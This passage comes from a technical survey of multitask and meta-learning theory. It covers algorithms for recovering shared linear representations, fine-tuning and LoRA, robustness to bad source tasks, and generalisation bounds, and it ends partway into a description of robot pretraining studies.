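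Shimizu proposes a check for people who receive a pretrained representation without its source data. The same pretraining produces different representations when it starts from different random points. If the source tasks determine everything the new task needs, those representations should give nearly the same answer on the new task, but if the source tasks don't cover a relevant direction, the answers may differ. The test measures whether they differ more than chance would explain. A large difference is evidence against transfer, but agreement does not prove that transfer works, since every version may lack the same information.

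## Can the shared representation be found in practice?

The bounds apply to a learner that has found the exact minimum of the joint problem. For linear features and random inputs, several efficient algorithms provably get close to the shared representation, sometimes from very few examples per source task. The guarantees for deep networks are much weaker.

### Why the joint problem is hard

Let B be the d × K matrix whose columns are the K feature directions, and let wₜ be the vector of the K head weights of task t. The prediction for an input x on task t is ⟨x, Bwₜ⟩. If either B or the heads were known, finding the other would be an ordinary least-squares problem, but both are unknown and the prediction depends on their product.

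Learning B and the heads together is not a convex problem. In a convex problem, the point halfway between two best solutions is also a best solution. Here, reversing the signs of B and all the heads leaves every prediction unchanged, so doing this to one best solution gives another. The point halfway between them is the model whose weights are all 0, which predicts 0 for every input. Gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves, because changing either B or the heads has no effect on the predictions while the other is 0.

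Thekumparampil, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Linear Meta-Learning by Alternating Minimization*, point out that finding the shared representation is NP-hard in general, because it includes filling in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix. This means no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. Most results below avoid the hard cases by assuming random inputs, usually normally distributed with the same variance in every direction.

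The bounds of Maurer and colleagues that hold for every h still apply when a learner misses the exact minimum. In the earlier example with a million source tasks, an average training loss of 0.10 guarantees a transfer risk of at most 0.165. A high training loss is harder to interpret, because the classes may be too weak or the algorithm may have stopped at a poor solution.

### The least data any method needs

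In *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020) study outputs of the form y = ⟨x, Bwₜ⟩ + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and the heads wₜ have length about 1 and together use all K directions. They measure the error of a learned subspace by sin θ, where θ is the largest angle between the learned subspace and the true one. If sin θ = 1, the learner has missed some direction entirely.

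When the learner freezes this subspace and fits a head to m examples of a new task, the squared error is of order sin²θ + K/m, compared with d/m for learning the task alone. With d = 1,000, K = 10, sin θ = 0.1 and m = 100, sin²θ + K/m is 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. The sin²θ term does not shrink as m grows, so learning the task alone reaches the same error at about 100,000 examples.

They also prove that no method can guarantee a sin θ below order √(dK/(nT)). This is consistent with the number of unknowns, since specifying a K-dimensional subspace takes K(d − K) numbers. In the example, any method needs on the order of 10,000 source examples to learn anything useful about the whole subspace, and about a million to reach sin θ = 0.1.

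### The method of moments

The first algorithm of Tripuraneni and colleagues involves no search at all:

1. Pool the examples of all source tasks. The algorithm does not need to know which example came from which task.
2. Compute the d × d matrix M, the average of y²xxᵀ over all nT examples.
3. Return the K eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues.

This works because y tends to be large, positive or negative, when x has a large component along the task's weight vector vₜ = Bwₜ. Averaging yx instead would give only the average weight vector, which is 0 if the tasks cancel out. Squaring y prevents this. For normal inputs, the expected value of M is

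2Γ + (1 + tr Γ)I,

where Γ is the average of vₜvₜᵀ and tr Γ is its trace. The second part adds the same amount in every direction, while Γ adds something only inside the shared subspace. With ten equally used directions, the eigenvalues are 2.2 inside the subspace and 2 outside it.

The gap is 2/K, and random fluctuations in M are of order √(d/(nT)). Dividing the fluctuations by the gap gives an error sin θ of order √(dK²/(nT)), up to logarithms. The method therefore needs about K times the minimum data, or 100,000 examples in the running example. They can come from 100,000 tasks with one example each, even though no task could be learned from its one example alone. *Towards Sample-efficient Overparameterized Meta-learning* (2022) gives a moments estimator that needs only order dK examples in total, provided that each source task has enough of them.

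The method's error does not vanish when the noise does, because y²xxᵀ varies between samples even if every y is exact. The method also relies heavily on the inputs being normally distributed. If each coordinate of x is instead +1 or −1 at random, and each task's output is a copy of one coordinate, then y² is always 1 and M does not depend on which coordinates the tasks copy. *A Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Meta-Learning* (2020) reports an experiment in which the estimator could not find the subspace for the features used.

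Guo and Moothedath (2026), in *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, do not assume normally distributed inputs. They average yx within each task and take the main directions of these average vectors. The expected value of each average is the input covariance matrix times vₜ. The main directions therefore span the shared subspace only if multiplying by the covariance matrix keeps vectors from that subspace inside it, as it does when the inputs have equal variance in all directions.

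### Alternating minimisation

The method of Thekumparampil and colleagues uses the fact that each half of the problem is easy:

1. Start from a rough estimate of the subspace, for example from the method of moments.
2. Hold B fixed and fit each task's head by least squares, with K unknowns per task.
3. Hold the heads fixed and fit B by least squares to the data from all tasks, with dK unknowns.
4. Make the columns of B perpendicular and of length 1, then return to step 2.

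From a good enough start, this needs on the order of K² examples per task and dK² in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the running example, that means 1,000 tasks with 100 examples each, whereas a task learned alone would need 1,000 examples. The final error is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so it goes to zero when there is no noise. But with noise of variance 1, using the method of moments to get a good enough start raises the total to order dK³, or a million examples.

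The number of examples per task also has to grow with ln T, because with more tasks, it is more likely that some have very unrepresentative inputs, which make their heads inaccurate. A second version uses only well-behaved tasks in each round and removes this growth when the noise is small.

Even and Massoulié (2025), in *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression*, remove the product by limiting the trace norm of the matrix of weight vectors, as Maurer and Pontil did. This makes the problem convex. Their analysis covers other convex losses, such as the log loss for yes-or-no labels. For squared loss, they report that earlier guarantees for this approach required T well above d and n well above √(dK), which is 100 here.

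### Gradient descent

Engineers usually train B and the heads together by gradient descent. Tripuraneni and colleagues add a penalty to the loss that keeps B and the heads at similar scales. They show that every local minimum of this loss inside a certain region gives a subspace close to the true one, once nT is at least of order K⁴ max(d, T). In the running example, this amounts to at least 10,000 examples per task. The result does not guarantee that gradient descent ends inside the region.

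Ding, Du and Fang (2026), in *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning*, prove that a two-phase version reaches a good solution from a random start. The first phase begins with very small random weights and takes plain gradient steps on the joint squared loss. The second adds a similar penalty on the difference in scale between B and the heads. Apart from logarithms, the number of steps does not grow with d. For T ≤ d, the squared error of the source tasks' weight vectors is on average of order

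σ²dK/(nT),

where σ² is the noise variance. This matches the lower bound up to logarithms. Learning each task alone gives σ²d/n, so sharing divides the error by T/K.

The theorem's weakness is that it needs a lot of data from each task. It assumes that, for every vector v in d dimensions, the average of ⟨x, v⟩² over a task's n examples is close to ‖v‖². If n is below d, some nonzero v is perpendicular to all the inputs and the assumption fails. With normally distributed inputs, the proof needs n to be of order dK, or 10,000 in the example. Learning a task alone from that many examples already gives an error of 0.1 when σ² = 1, and sharing across 100 tasks reduces it to 0.01. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can improve estimates that are already good, but it does not cover source tasks with too little data to learn alone.

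The number of examples required per task also rises steeply when the tasks use some directions more than others. If the largest singular value of the true weight matrix is twice the smallest nonzero one, the formula with its constants set to 1 gives about 4 million.

| Method | Examples per source task | Examples in total | Total for d = T = 1,000, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | – | dK | 10,000 |
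| Method of moments | 1 | dK² | 100,000 |
| Alternating minimisation, good start | K² | dK² | 100,000 |
| Alternating minimisation, moments start | K² | dK³ | 1,000,000 |
| Local minima of the joint loss | K⁴ | K⁴ max(d, T) | 10,000,000 |
| Two-phase gradient descent | dK | dKT | 10,000,000 |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. It assumes that the noise has variance 1 (except for the good start) and that the tasks use all directions about equally.

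Ding and colleagues say their rate improves by a factor of K on those of earlier methods that minimise the joint loss, including alternating minimisation. Part of this gap comes from how the error is measured. Thekumparampil and colleagues bound the squared error summed over all K directions by order dK²/(nT), but the error for a head with no preferred direction is only about 1/K of that sum. Their bound therefore also implies order dK/(nT) on average over diverse source tasks when T is below d. For a particular new task, the two-phase method has the older rate, dK²/(nT) + K/m.

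### Very few examples per source task

The method of moments can work with one example per task because it relies on assumptions about the inputs. Aliakbarpour and colleagues allow any input distribution, so for half-spaces on K linear features they need K + 2 examples per task. That many examples can show that a representation is poor because, if no half-space in K dimensions fits a labelled set of points, then no half-space fits some K + 2 of those points.

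Such contradictions may be rare. Even if the best head on a poor representation errs on a fraction ε of inputs, most samples of K + 2 points may look fine. The number of source tasks in the guarantee is therefore

T = dK² · O(ln(1/ε)/ε)^(K+2).

With d = 1,000, K = 10, ε = 0.1 and the constant set to 1, this is about 2 × 10²¹ tasks. Raising n to order K ln(1/ε)/ε², about 2,300 examples per task, lowers the number of tasks to roughly dK²/ε⁴, or a billion. The number falls to order d if the learner may return something other than a single representation from 𝓗. These figures cover only the data needed, and the theorem does not give an efficient way to find the representation that is inconsistent with the fewest tasks.

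The simplest case needs far fewer tasks. It has one feature, and each task labels an input positive when the feature exceeds that task's threshold. A positive and a negative example from the same task contradict a candidate feature if its value is higher on the negative one. Two examples per task are then enough, given on the order of d ln(1/ε)/ε² tasks, or about 230,000 in the example.

Even and Massoulié find a similar requirement for general convex losses. With one example per task, choosing the K-dimensional subspace that best fits the data can still recover the true one, but the number of tasks must grow exponentially with K. For squared loss and normal inputs, the method of moments needs only on the order of dK² tasks.

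### MAML and ANIL

Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) looks for starting weights from which a few gradient steps on a new task give a low loss. Its objective does not explicitly include learning a representation. Almost No Inner Loop (ANIL) is a variant in which those task-specific steps change only the head. *MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations* (Collins, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2022) shows that both methods can still recover the shared subspace in the linear setting.

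In each round, ANIL draws a batch of tasks and takes one gradient step on the head for each, from a common starting head. It then updates B and the starting head to reduce the average loss after those steps. With unlimited data, a simplified version that ignores second derivatives changes B to

B(I − β avg wₜwₜᵀ) + B* (β avg wₜ*wₜᵀ),

where wₜ is the adapted head, B* and wₜ* are the true features and head, β is the step size, and the averages are over the batch. The first part shrinks the old features and the second adds true ones. If the adapted heads point in many directions, the update improves all K features at once.

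Without the task-specific steps, all tasks in the batch use one head, so an update can improve B in only one direction. In the experiments of Collins and colleagues, that head barely changed direction during training, and the method failed to find the subspace. This comparison does not show that solving the joint problem would also fail, because there every task has its own head.

With unlimited data and diverse tasks, the error of ANIL shrinks exponentially if the starting head is 0 and the largest angle θ between the starting and true subspaces satisfies sin θ < √0.9, or θ below about 72 degrees. A random start usually doesn't meet this condition. It requires cos θ to exceed 0.32, but for two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 1,000-dimensional space, cos θ is typically about 0.01. MAML needs a much better start, with sin θ of order K^(−3/4) even for perfectly diverse tasks, or θ of about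 10 degrees for K = 10. Its task-specific steps change the features as well as the head, which can counteract the improvement.

Collins and colleagues' theorem for limited data covers only ANIL. Full ANIL needs order K³ + K³d/b examples of each task, where b is the number of tasks in a batch. With K = 10 and d = 1,000, the K³ term alone equals d, so there is no clear saving. The simplified version needs order K² + (dK + K³)/b, or about 111 examples of each task with batches of 1,000 tasks. Each round draws new tasks, so both counts apply to every round. The subspace error stops falling at a level that depends on the amount of data.

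### Nonlinear networks

*Sample Efficient Subspace-based Representations for Nonlinear Meta-Learning* (2021) extends the moments estimator to tasks whose outputs are nonlinear functions of the same K linear features. Even and Massoulié also cite an analysis of two-layer networks trained on many tasks. But none of the theorems in this section shows that gradient descent on a deep network finds a nearly optimal shared representation, or how much data it would need.

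Maurer and colleagues' bounds that hold for every h apply to deep networks with smooth heads, but they do not imply that training will reach a low loss.

In experiments, training on several tasks often finds a useful shared representation. Zhang and colleagues trained a convolutional network with a shared representation on 5, 10 or 20 simulated control tasks, then fitted a new head to 100 demonstrations of another task. The error in imitating the expert's actions fell as the number of source tasks rose, and when demonstrations were scarce, the shared network did better than one trained from scratch on the new task.

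## When does a shared representation fail or do harm?

If a frozen representation does not suit a new task, part of the error remains no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects. Poor source tasks can also make the representation worse.

### A new task outside the shared subspace

In the half-space example, with inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere, the error is the angle between the learned vector and the task vector u, divided by 180°. Suppose the learner knows the shared subspace exactly, but u lies 30° away from it. Every linear head on the frozen features gives a vector inside the subspace, so the learned vector is at least 30° from u, and the learner misclassifies at least 30/180 of inputs, about 17%.

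A more flexible head would not help, because the part of the input that the features leave out is equally likely to favour either label, whatever the feature values. The linear head's prediction is already the best one possible from these features.

Learning the task on its own has no such floor. A simple method adds up the positive examples and subtracts the negative ones, using all d inputs. After m examples, this sum has a length of about m√(2/(πd)) along u and about √m across it, so the tangent of its angle to u is about √(πd/(2m)). The same method applied to the K frozen features converges much faster, but to an angle of 30°. For d = 1,000 and K = 10, the errors are roughly as follows.

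| Examples of the new task | Frozen representation | Learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 19% | 39% |
| 4,600 | 17% | 17% |
| 20,000 | 17% | 9% |

A better method of learning alone would overtake the shared representation sooner, but the lower bound for learning alone shows that every equivariant method needs at least about 750 examples to get within 30° of u. Arora and colleagues saw the same kind of crossover with their simulated swimmer. A representation with too few features similarly leaves some error that more examples can't remove.

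### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removes the floor by letting the new task's data change the representation as well as the head. *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning* (Chua, Lei and Lee, 2021) analyses this for tasks that share a representation only approximately. In the linear case, the weight vector of task t is Bwₜ + δₜ, where B holds the K shared directions and δₜ is a deviation of length at most δ₀. The paper's method, AdaptRep, learns a separate head and a small correction to B for each source task during source training, then does the same for the new task.

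With unlimited source data, the excess risk on a new task is at most of order

σ²K/m + σδ₀√(‖C‖₁/m),

or σ²d/m if that is smaller. Here σ² is the noise variance and ‖C‖₁ the trace of the input covariance matrix. Both terms go to zero as m grows.

However, the bound often guarantees no more than a simpler method would. Ignoring the deviation adds at most ‖C‖_∞δ₀² to the error of a learner that knows B, while learning the new task alone gives an error of about σ²d/m. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the fine-tuning term σδ₀√(‖C‖₁/m) is the geometric mean of these two errors, so it can't be below the smaller one. The bound improves on both only if the effective dimension of the inputs is well below d. It also requires m to be well above d, so it does not apply to tasks with a handful of demonstrations. Chua and colleagues' bound for two-layer networks does not have this requirement,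 but it assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network is almost linear in them.

Fine-tuning only after joint training can be too late. Chua and colleagues give an example in which the inputs have variance 1 in K directions and only K/d in the others. One part of each task vector lies in an unknown K-dimensional subspace of the low-variance directions, and the learner should find this subspace. The other part is a deviation of length 1 in the high-variance directions. Although the deviation is short, it accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the noiseless outputs, so ordinary joint training with K features learns the high-variance directions and misses the subspace.

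A new task then has to find its other part from its own data. Even with unlimited source data, the worst-case error is of order σ²d/m, the same as for learning the task alone. Adding a correction for the deviation at the end does not change this. AdaptRep finds the right subspace because it can treat the deviations as corrections. For a fixed K, its error is at most of order σ/√m. With σ = 1, d = m = 10,000 and constants set to 1, this gives 0.01, compared with 1 for learning alone. In simulations with K = 2 and 1,000 source tasks, joint training missed the subspace, and AdaptRep had a much lower error on the hardest new tasks.

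This failure depends on limiting the learner to K features. All the task vectors lie in a single 2K-dimensional space, so an ordinary frozen representation with 2K features would fit every task exactly. Its error would be of order σ²K/m, below AdaptRep's bound.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models, leaves each weight matrix as it is and adds a low-rank correction, which has far fewer numbers to learn. Block, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) study it in *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models*, using linear tasks whose true matrices are A* + UₜUₜᵀ, where A* is common to all tasks and UₜUₜᵀ has rank r. Fitting a single matrix to all T source tasks gives A* plus the average of their T task-specific parts. For a new task, the correction has to remove that average and add the new task's own part. Doing both takes rank r(T + 1), so a correction of rank r is not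 enough. If the task-specific parts are equally large and use perpendicular directions, the remaining squared error is about 1/T of the squared size of one such part, so the problem is worst when there are few source tasks.

Block and colleagues instead give every source task its own low-rank correction during training. With unlimited source data, any exact minimum of this objective allows a perfect correction for a new task, and three source tasks are enough to determine A*. The method also improved a language model's predictions of how conversations between different personas continue.

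*When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) analyses a simple model in which stronger pretraining gives a better starting point but can slow the LoRA training that follows.

### Good averages and bad tasks

The transfer guarantee of Maurer and colleagues limits only the average loss over new tasks. A mean error of 5% still allows one new task in ten to have an error of 50%. By Markov's inequality, a mean error of 0.5% limits such tasks to one in a hundred. Because the terms of Theorem 2 shrink as 1/√T and 1/√n, making the bound ten times smaller takes 100 times as many source tasks (T) and 100 times as many examples of each (n).

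Testing the particular task takes much less data. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 independent examples that the learner did not train on are enough to measure its error to within 10 percentage points with 95% probability. The same examples can show whether a predictor trained on the new task alone would do better.

The guarantee also assumes that new tasks come from the same environment as the source tasks. If they come from a different environment, in which no kind of task is more than C times as common as before, their average loss is at most C times the original average. With C = 3, a mean error of 5% could rise to as much as 15%. If the new environment contains tasks that the old one never produces, no such C exists and the theorem gives no guarantee.

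Such a shift can remove the benefit in practice. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (Tian, Gu and Feng, 2023) cites a 2019 study in which Raghu and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, helped little with medical images.

### Unrelated source tasks

A source task unrelated to the others can make the shared representation worse for them. Suppose 100 tasks have weight vectors of length 1 that use ten shared directions equally, so their squared lengths add up to 10 in each direction. One more task has a weight vector perpendicular to all ten. With plenty of data, squared loss and inputs that vary equally in all directions, jointly training a ten-feature representation keeps the ten directions with the largest totals. If the unrelated vector is longer than √10, about 3.2, its direction replaces one of the shared ones, and the other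 tasks' weight vectors lose a tenth of their squared length on average.

A mistake in units could make a shared representation fail or do harm. For example, recording one task's joint angles in degrees instead of radians makes its weight vector 57 times as long. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) also warns that differences between tasks can make joint training worse than training each task separately.

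### The no-free-lunch theorems

If the learner knew which source tasks were useful, it could ignore the rest. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) ask whether it can identify the useful tasks from the data. They consider T source tasks, each a binary classification problem with n examples, and a new task with m examples. The same classifier is best for every task, which ought to make sharing easy because the learner needs neither a shared representation nor separate heads.

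The sources differ in how much they reveal about the new task. A source has transfer exponent ρ if, for some constant C and every classifier g in the class,

excess error of g on the new task ≤ C · (excess error of g on the source)^(1/ρ).

If ρ = 1, an excess error of 0.01 on the source task guarantees an excess error of order 0.01 on the new task. If ρ = 2, it guarantees only order 0.1, and if ρ is infinite, the source may be useless. N source examples are roughly as useful as N^(1/ρ) examples of the new task, so with ρ = 2, 10,000 source examples are about as useful as 100 from the new task. The exponent can change if the source and new task are swapped, because one task may provide many examples near the boundary between the labels and the other very few.

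The results also depend on the label noise, described by a number β between 0 and 1. With N examples of one task, the lowest excess error a learner can guarantee is of order N^(−1/(2−β)). This is 1/N when β = 1, which includes the case of noiseless labels, and 1/√N when β = 0.

A learner that knows only how the sources rank by transfer exponent can come close to the best possible rate. An adaptive learner has the examples but not the ranking. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that if β < 1, n < 2/β − 1 and there are enough sources, no adaptive learner can guarantee an excess error below order m^(−1/(2−β)), the rate achievable from the new task's m examples alone. With the ranking, the error can be as small as desired.

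The proof uses two kinds of source, and the only unknown is the correct label of one input, x₁. A benign source always produces x₁ with its correct label, so n examples from it are n identical, correctly labeled copies. A noisy source seldom produces x₁, and when it does, the label is almost equally likely to be right or wrong. It can therefore by chance produce n copies of x₁ with the same wrong label.

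For example, suppose that n = 3 and noisy sources show x₁ one time in ten. About one noisy source in 8,000 produces three copies of x₁ with the wrong label, and about as many produce three copies with the correct one. A million noisy sources give around 125 of each, and the two counts typically differ by about 16. Ten benign sources would be too few to detect against this variation, although a single example from any of them would reveal the correct label if the learner knew that the source was benign.

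The condition n < 2/β − 1 is restrictive, allowing up to 18 examples per source for β = 0.1 but only two for β = 0.5. Hanneke and Kpotufe left open whether more examples would let a learner compare and rank the sources. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, show that the impossibility holds for every n if the number of sources is at least n^(nβ/(1−β)).

In the construction, the "fair" sources have the same distribution as the new task, but even their labels are noisy. The other sources show x₁ less often and with a still less reliable label. The learner sees no examples of the new task itself. No adaptive learner can guarantee an excess error below order (n√T)^(−1/(2−β)). A learner that knows which sources are fair achieves an excess error below order (nt)^(−1/(2−β)), where t > √T is the number of fair sources.

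Unlike in the 2020 result, the adaptive learner's error here can still fall as T grows, but more slowly than it could. Pooling all the data comes within a logarithmic factor of the best adaptive rate in this construction. For β = 0.5, n = 5 and T = 3,125, there are about 214 fair sources, and the two rates differ by a factor of 2.4, ignoring constants.

The theorem also has limited practical relevance because it requires more sources than anyone will collect. For β = 0.5, the number of sources T must be at least nⁿ, which is 10 billion for n = 10 and 10²⁰⁰ for n = 100. When T grows no faster than a power of ln n, pooling is close to optimal. Hanneke and Xu leave the large range between these two cases open.

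Pooling can also be a poor choice. In another of their examples, one source has informative labels and all the others have coin flips for labels. Once T is of order n, the pooled learner's error no longer falls as n grows. A better method finds the set of classifiers that each source's data do not clearly contradict, and then picks one that is in all of these sets. The coin-flip sources rarely rule out any classifier, so the informative source determines the choice, and the error is of order 1/n.

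Neither theorem contradicts the bounds for shared representations, because both theorems concern reaching the best rate on one task without knowing which sources are good. Theorem 1 of Maurer and colleagues covers the average over the source tasks, and its head term stays of order 1/√n however many tasks there are. As Hanneke and Kpotufe point out, any guarantee for the worst task derived from such an average depends on n alone. The faster bounds of Du and colleagues assume that every source task fits the shared representation with the same noise level, so the learner has no bad sources to identify.

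Adaptive learning also works under some conditions. When β = 1, pooling is nearly optimal for every task. With two actions, this case includes experts who always act the same way in the same state, if all tasks share one best policy and the class contains it. Pooling also does well at any noise level if a fixed share of the examples, say a third, comes from sources with small transfer exponents.

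### Robust multitask learning

For linear representations, several methods limit the damage from bad source tasks. Tian and colleagues allow a fraction ε of the tasks to be arbitrary, and the learner does not know which. Each of the remaining tasks has its own K-dimensional subspace, and the sine of its largest angle to a central subspace is at most h. Their spectral method estimates each task's weight vector with an error of at most order

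√(dK/(nT)) + √(K/n) + h + √(εK),

or √(d/n), the error of learning alone, if that is smaller. The bound holds for each of the good tasks separately, not only for their average. A second method, which penalises the distance between each task's subspace and a common one, has an outlier term of εK√(Kd/n) instead of √(εK).

The following errors are for d = 1,000, K = 10, n = T = 10,000 and h = 0, with constants set to 1 and logarithms left out.

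| Arbitrary tasks | Spectral method | Penalised method | Learning alone | Lower bound for any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

So neither method has a proven advantage over learning each task alone in this example once 5% of the tasks are arbitrary. The lower bound does not rule out much better methods.

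No method can remove the term h, which corresponds to the 30° example. In that example, sharing stops helping once √(d/n) falls below sin 30° = 0.5, at about four examples per input dimension.

Huang, Feng and Ying (2025), in *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination*, aim at much larger shares of bad tasks:

1. Fit every task alone and collect the weight vectors in a matrix.
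2. Keep every direction in which the matrix has a singular value above the noise level, even if this gives more than K directions.
3. Fit each task again, with a penalty on the distance from its best predictor within those directions.

A corrupted task can add a direction in the second step, but it does not displace a true one, as it would if only K directions were allowed. If a task fits the shared directions badly, the penalty in the third step lets its result stay close to that of learning the task alone. In simulations with up to 80% of the tasks corrupted, the method did better than alternatives that need to know K and the share of corrupted tasks.

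However, the method needs more examples per task than there are input dimensions, because it begins by learning every task alone. The theory also assumes that the inputs of the good tasks vary substantially in every direction. *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (2026) identifies this assumption as a significant limitation of earlier robust analyses, and considers inputs that vary very little in many directions. Camera images are usually like this, because neighbouring pixels tend to change together.

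## Do trained networks and robots show the predicted saving?

Robots trained on many tasks need fewer demonstrations of a new one, often a third to a fifth as many. The theorems do not predict this figure. Their upper limit on a neural network's loss is usually far above the largest loss possible. Most robot studies also change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving comes from the shared representation.

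### A small network in the transfer theorem

Theorem 2 of Maurer and colleagues requires the Gaussian average G(𝓗(X)) of the class of representations. Consider a network with d = 1,000 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and K = 10 features:

h(x) = Vσ(Wx),

where σ replaces negative numbers with zero. A norm-based bound limits the size of the weights instead of counting them. Let ‖W‖ be the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If ‖V‖ and ‖W‖ have fixed limits and no input is longer than r, then

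G(𝓗(X)) ≤ √(5K) ‖V‖ ‖W‖ r √(nT).

The derivation works backwards through the network. The best V points along the hidden units' summed response to the noise, which gives the factor ‖V‖. Doubling a unit's incoming weights doubles its output, so ‖W‖ also factors out, leaving the best match to the noise that a single unit can achieve. The contraction lemma then removes σ.

Suppose that each input coordinate is about 1 in size, so r is about 31.6. Let the weights have a size that engineers commonly use at the start of training, with variance 2/1,000 in W and 1/100 in V. Then ‖W‖ is about 14.1 and ‖V‖ about 3.2, and the features are about 1 in size. The bound becomes 10,000√(nT). For heads with a slope of at most 1, the representation term of Theorem 2 is

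2.5 × 10,000/√T = 25,000/√T.

With the 300 source tasks of the kitchen simulation, the bound is about 1,450, although the loss never exceeds 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 63 billion source tasks. A second hidden layer of 100 units would multiply the bound by at least 14 and the number of tasks needed by at least 200, even though the features would typically stay the same size.

The bound is loose because it must hold for every matrix with the same Frobenius norm, including one that puts all its weight into a single direction and makes some inputs 14 times longer. Random weights instead shorten a typical input by about half.

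This problem remains even with better theorems about the number of tasks. Zhang and colleagues divide the complexity of the representation class by the number of tasks, even in the minimum amount of data their guarantee needs, but calculating that minimum still requires a value for the complexity. Counting degrees of freedom works better than multiplying norms. The 2025 study of intrinsic dimension obtained informative guarantees for deep multitask networks because the trained models needed few degrees of freedom, regardless of how many weights they had.

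### Faster rates when the loss is low

The usual error term shrinks like 1/√n, but it can shrink faster if some predictor in the class has a very low loss. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, a 2010 paper, covers losses whose slope changes gradually. Let a be the usual error term and L* the lowest loss available in the class. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess risk is at most

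a² + a√L*.

For a = 0.1, this is 0.06 when L* = 0.25, and 0.02 when L* = 0.01. When L* is zero, only a² remains, so the error falls like 1/n. The rate is called "optimistic" because it is faster when the problem is easy, without our having to assume that it is.

Watkins and colleagues extended this idea to shared representations in 2023. With diverse source tasks, their bound for a new task ranges from order 1/√m to order 1/m, with the faster rate when the achievable loss is low. For demonstrations, the faster rate again suits an expert who always acts the same way in the same state.

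*Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025) uses the training loss instead and allows tasks with different numbers of examples. Bounds of this type limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training risk and the true risk. If the limit is c and the training risk is zero, the true risk is at most 1 − e^(−c). For c = 0.05 this is 0.049, compared with 0.16 from the corresponding square-root bound. The improvement is useful for neural networks because they often fit their training data almost perfectly.

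However, squaring an error term reduces it only if it is below 1. In the small network, squaring 1,450 gives about two million. Even if the faster rate applied in full to the representation term, reducing it to 0.1 would take about six billion source tasks.

### Operator-theoretic bounds

Mohammadigohari, Borsani and Di Fatta (2026), in *Operator-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Multitask Deep Learning*, use more information about each layer than its norm by considering how the layer transforms functions. If g is a function of the layer's output, applying the layer and then g gives a function of the layer's input. The map from g to this new function is linear, even when the layer is not. They measure functions by a Sobolev norm of order s, which is large for functions that oscillate rapidly, and bound how much each layer can increase this norm.

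Suppose that a network has q layers of d units each. No weight matrix stretches an input by more than a factor C, and each changes volumes by a factor of at least D. Their bound on the network's complexity then contains the factor

(max(1, Cˢ)/√D)^q, with s > d/2.

Other factors describe the activations and the final map from the last layer to the K features. If we set all of those to 1, we can put this bound into Theorem 2 as well. For q = 3, the number of source tasks that brings the representation term down to 0.1 depends heavily on the weights:

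| Weight matrices | Factor | Source tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations (C = D = 1) | 1 | 630 |
| 10 units, half the directions doubled and half halved (s = 6) | 262,144 | 43 trillion |
| 100 units, same stretching (s = 51) | 10⁴⁶ | 8 × 10⁹⁴ |

The bound can be small when the weight matrices are close to rotations, but it grows exponentially with depth and width when a layer stretches some directions and shrinks others.

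The assumptions also exclude most networks for camera images. Every layer has to be invertible, or at least keep different inputs distinct while the network gets wider. This rules out networks that narrow from many pixels to a few features, and networks that use the common activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, since it maps many inputs to the same output. Mohammadigohari and colleagues tested networks on images of handwritten digits, but for those networks they computed modified quantities inspired by the theory, which they state are not values of the proved bounds. They have a separate bound without the exponent s, but only for one-dimensional inputs.

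The tasks in this analysis are different outputs of one network on the same inputs. A matrix M describes how closely the outputs are related. Suppose M has 1 on the diagonal and ρ everywhere else, and all T tasks turn out to have the same predictor. The complexity per task is then proportional to

1/√(n(1 + (T − 1)ρ)).

If ρ = 0, adding tasks saves nothing. If ρ = 0.5 and T = 300, the complexity is 12 times smaller, the same reduction that 150 times as many examples would give. The saving depends on choosing an M that matches the true relation between the tasks.

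### What the theory predicts for foundation models

Foundation models are large models trained first on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. In *Towards Few-Shot Adaptation of Foundation Models via Multitask Finetuning* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), the model also trains on several related tasks between these two stages. The guarantee requires both the number of tasks T and the total number of examples nT, with n per task, to exceed certain thresholds. Xu and colleagues conclude that once T is large enough, only the total matters, so adding tasks and adding examples per task are interchangeable.

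The bound also contains a mismatch term, the extra loss on the new task from using the representation that is best for the auxiliary tasks. More auxiliary data cannot reduce this term, so the theory predicts that pretraining on too few tasks, or on the wrong ones, will limit what a robot gains, however many demonstrations of each task it has.

### How many demonstrations pretraining saves

The Toyota Research Institute made the most careful measurements. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), its researchers pretrained robot policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, drawn from public data and more than 500 of the institute's own tasks. For each test task, they fine-tuned a pretrained policy and compared it with a policy trained from scratch on that task alone. They ran 1,800 real-world trials in random order, normally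 50 for each policy on each task. The evaluators did not know which policy was controlling the robot.

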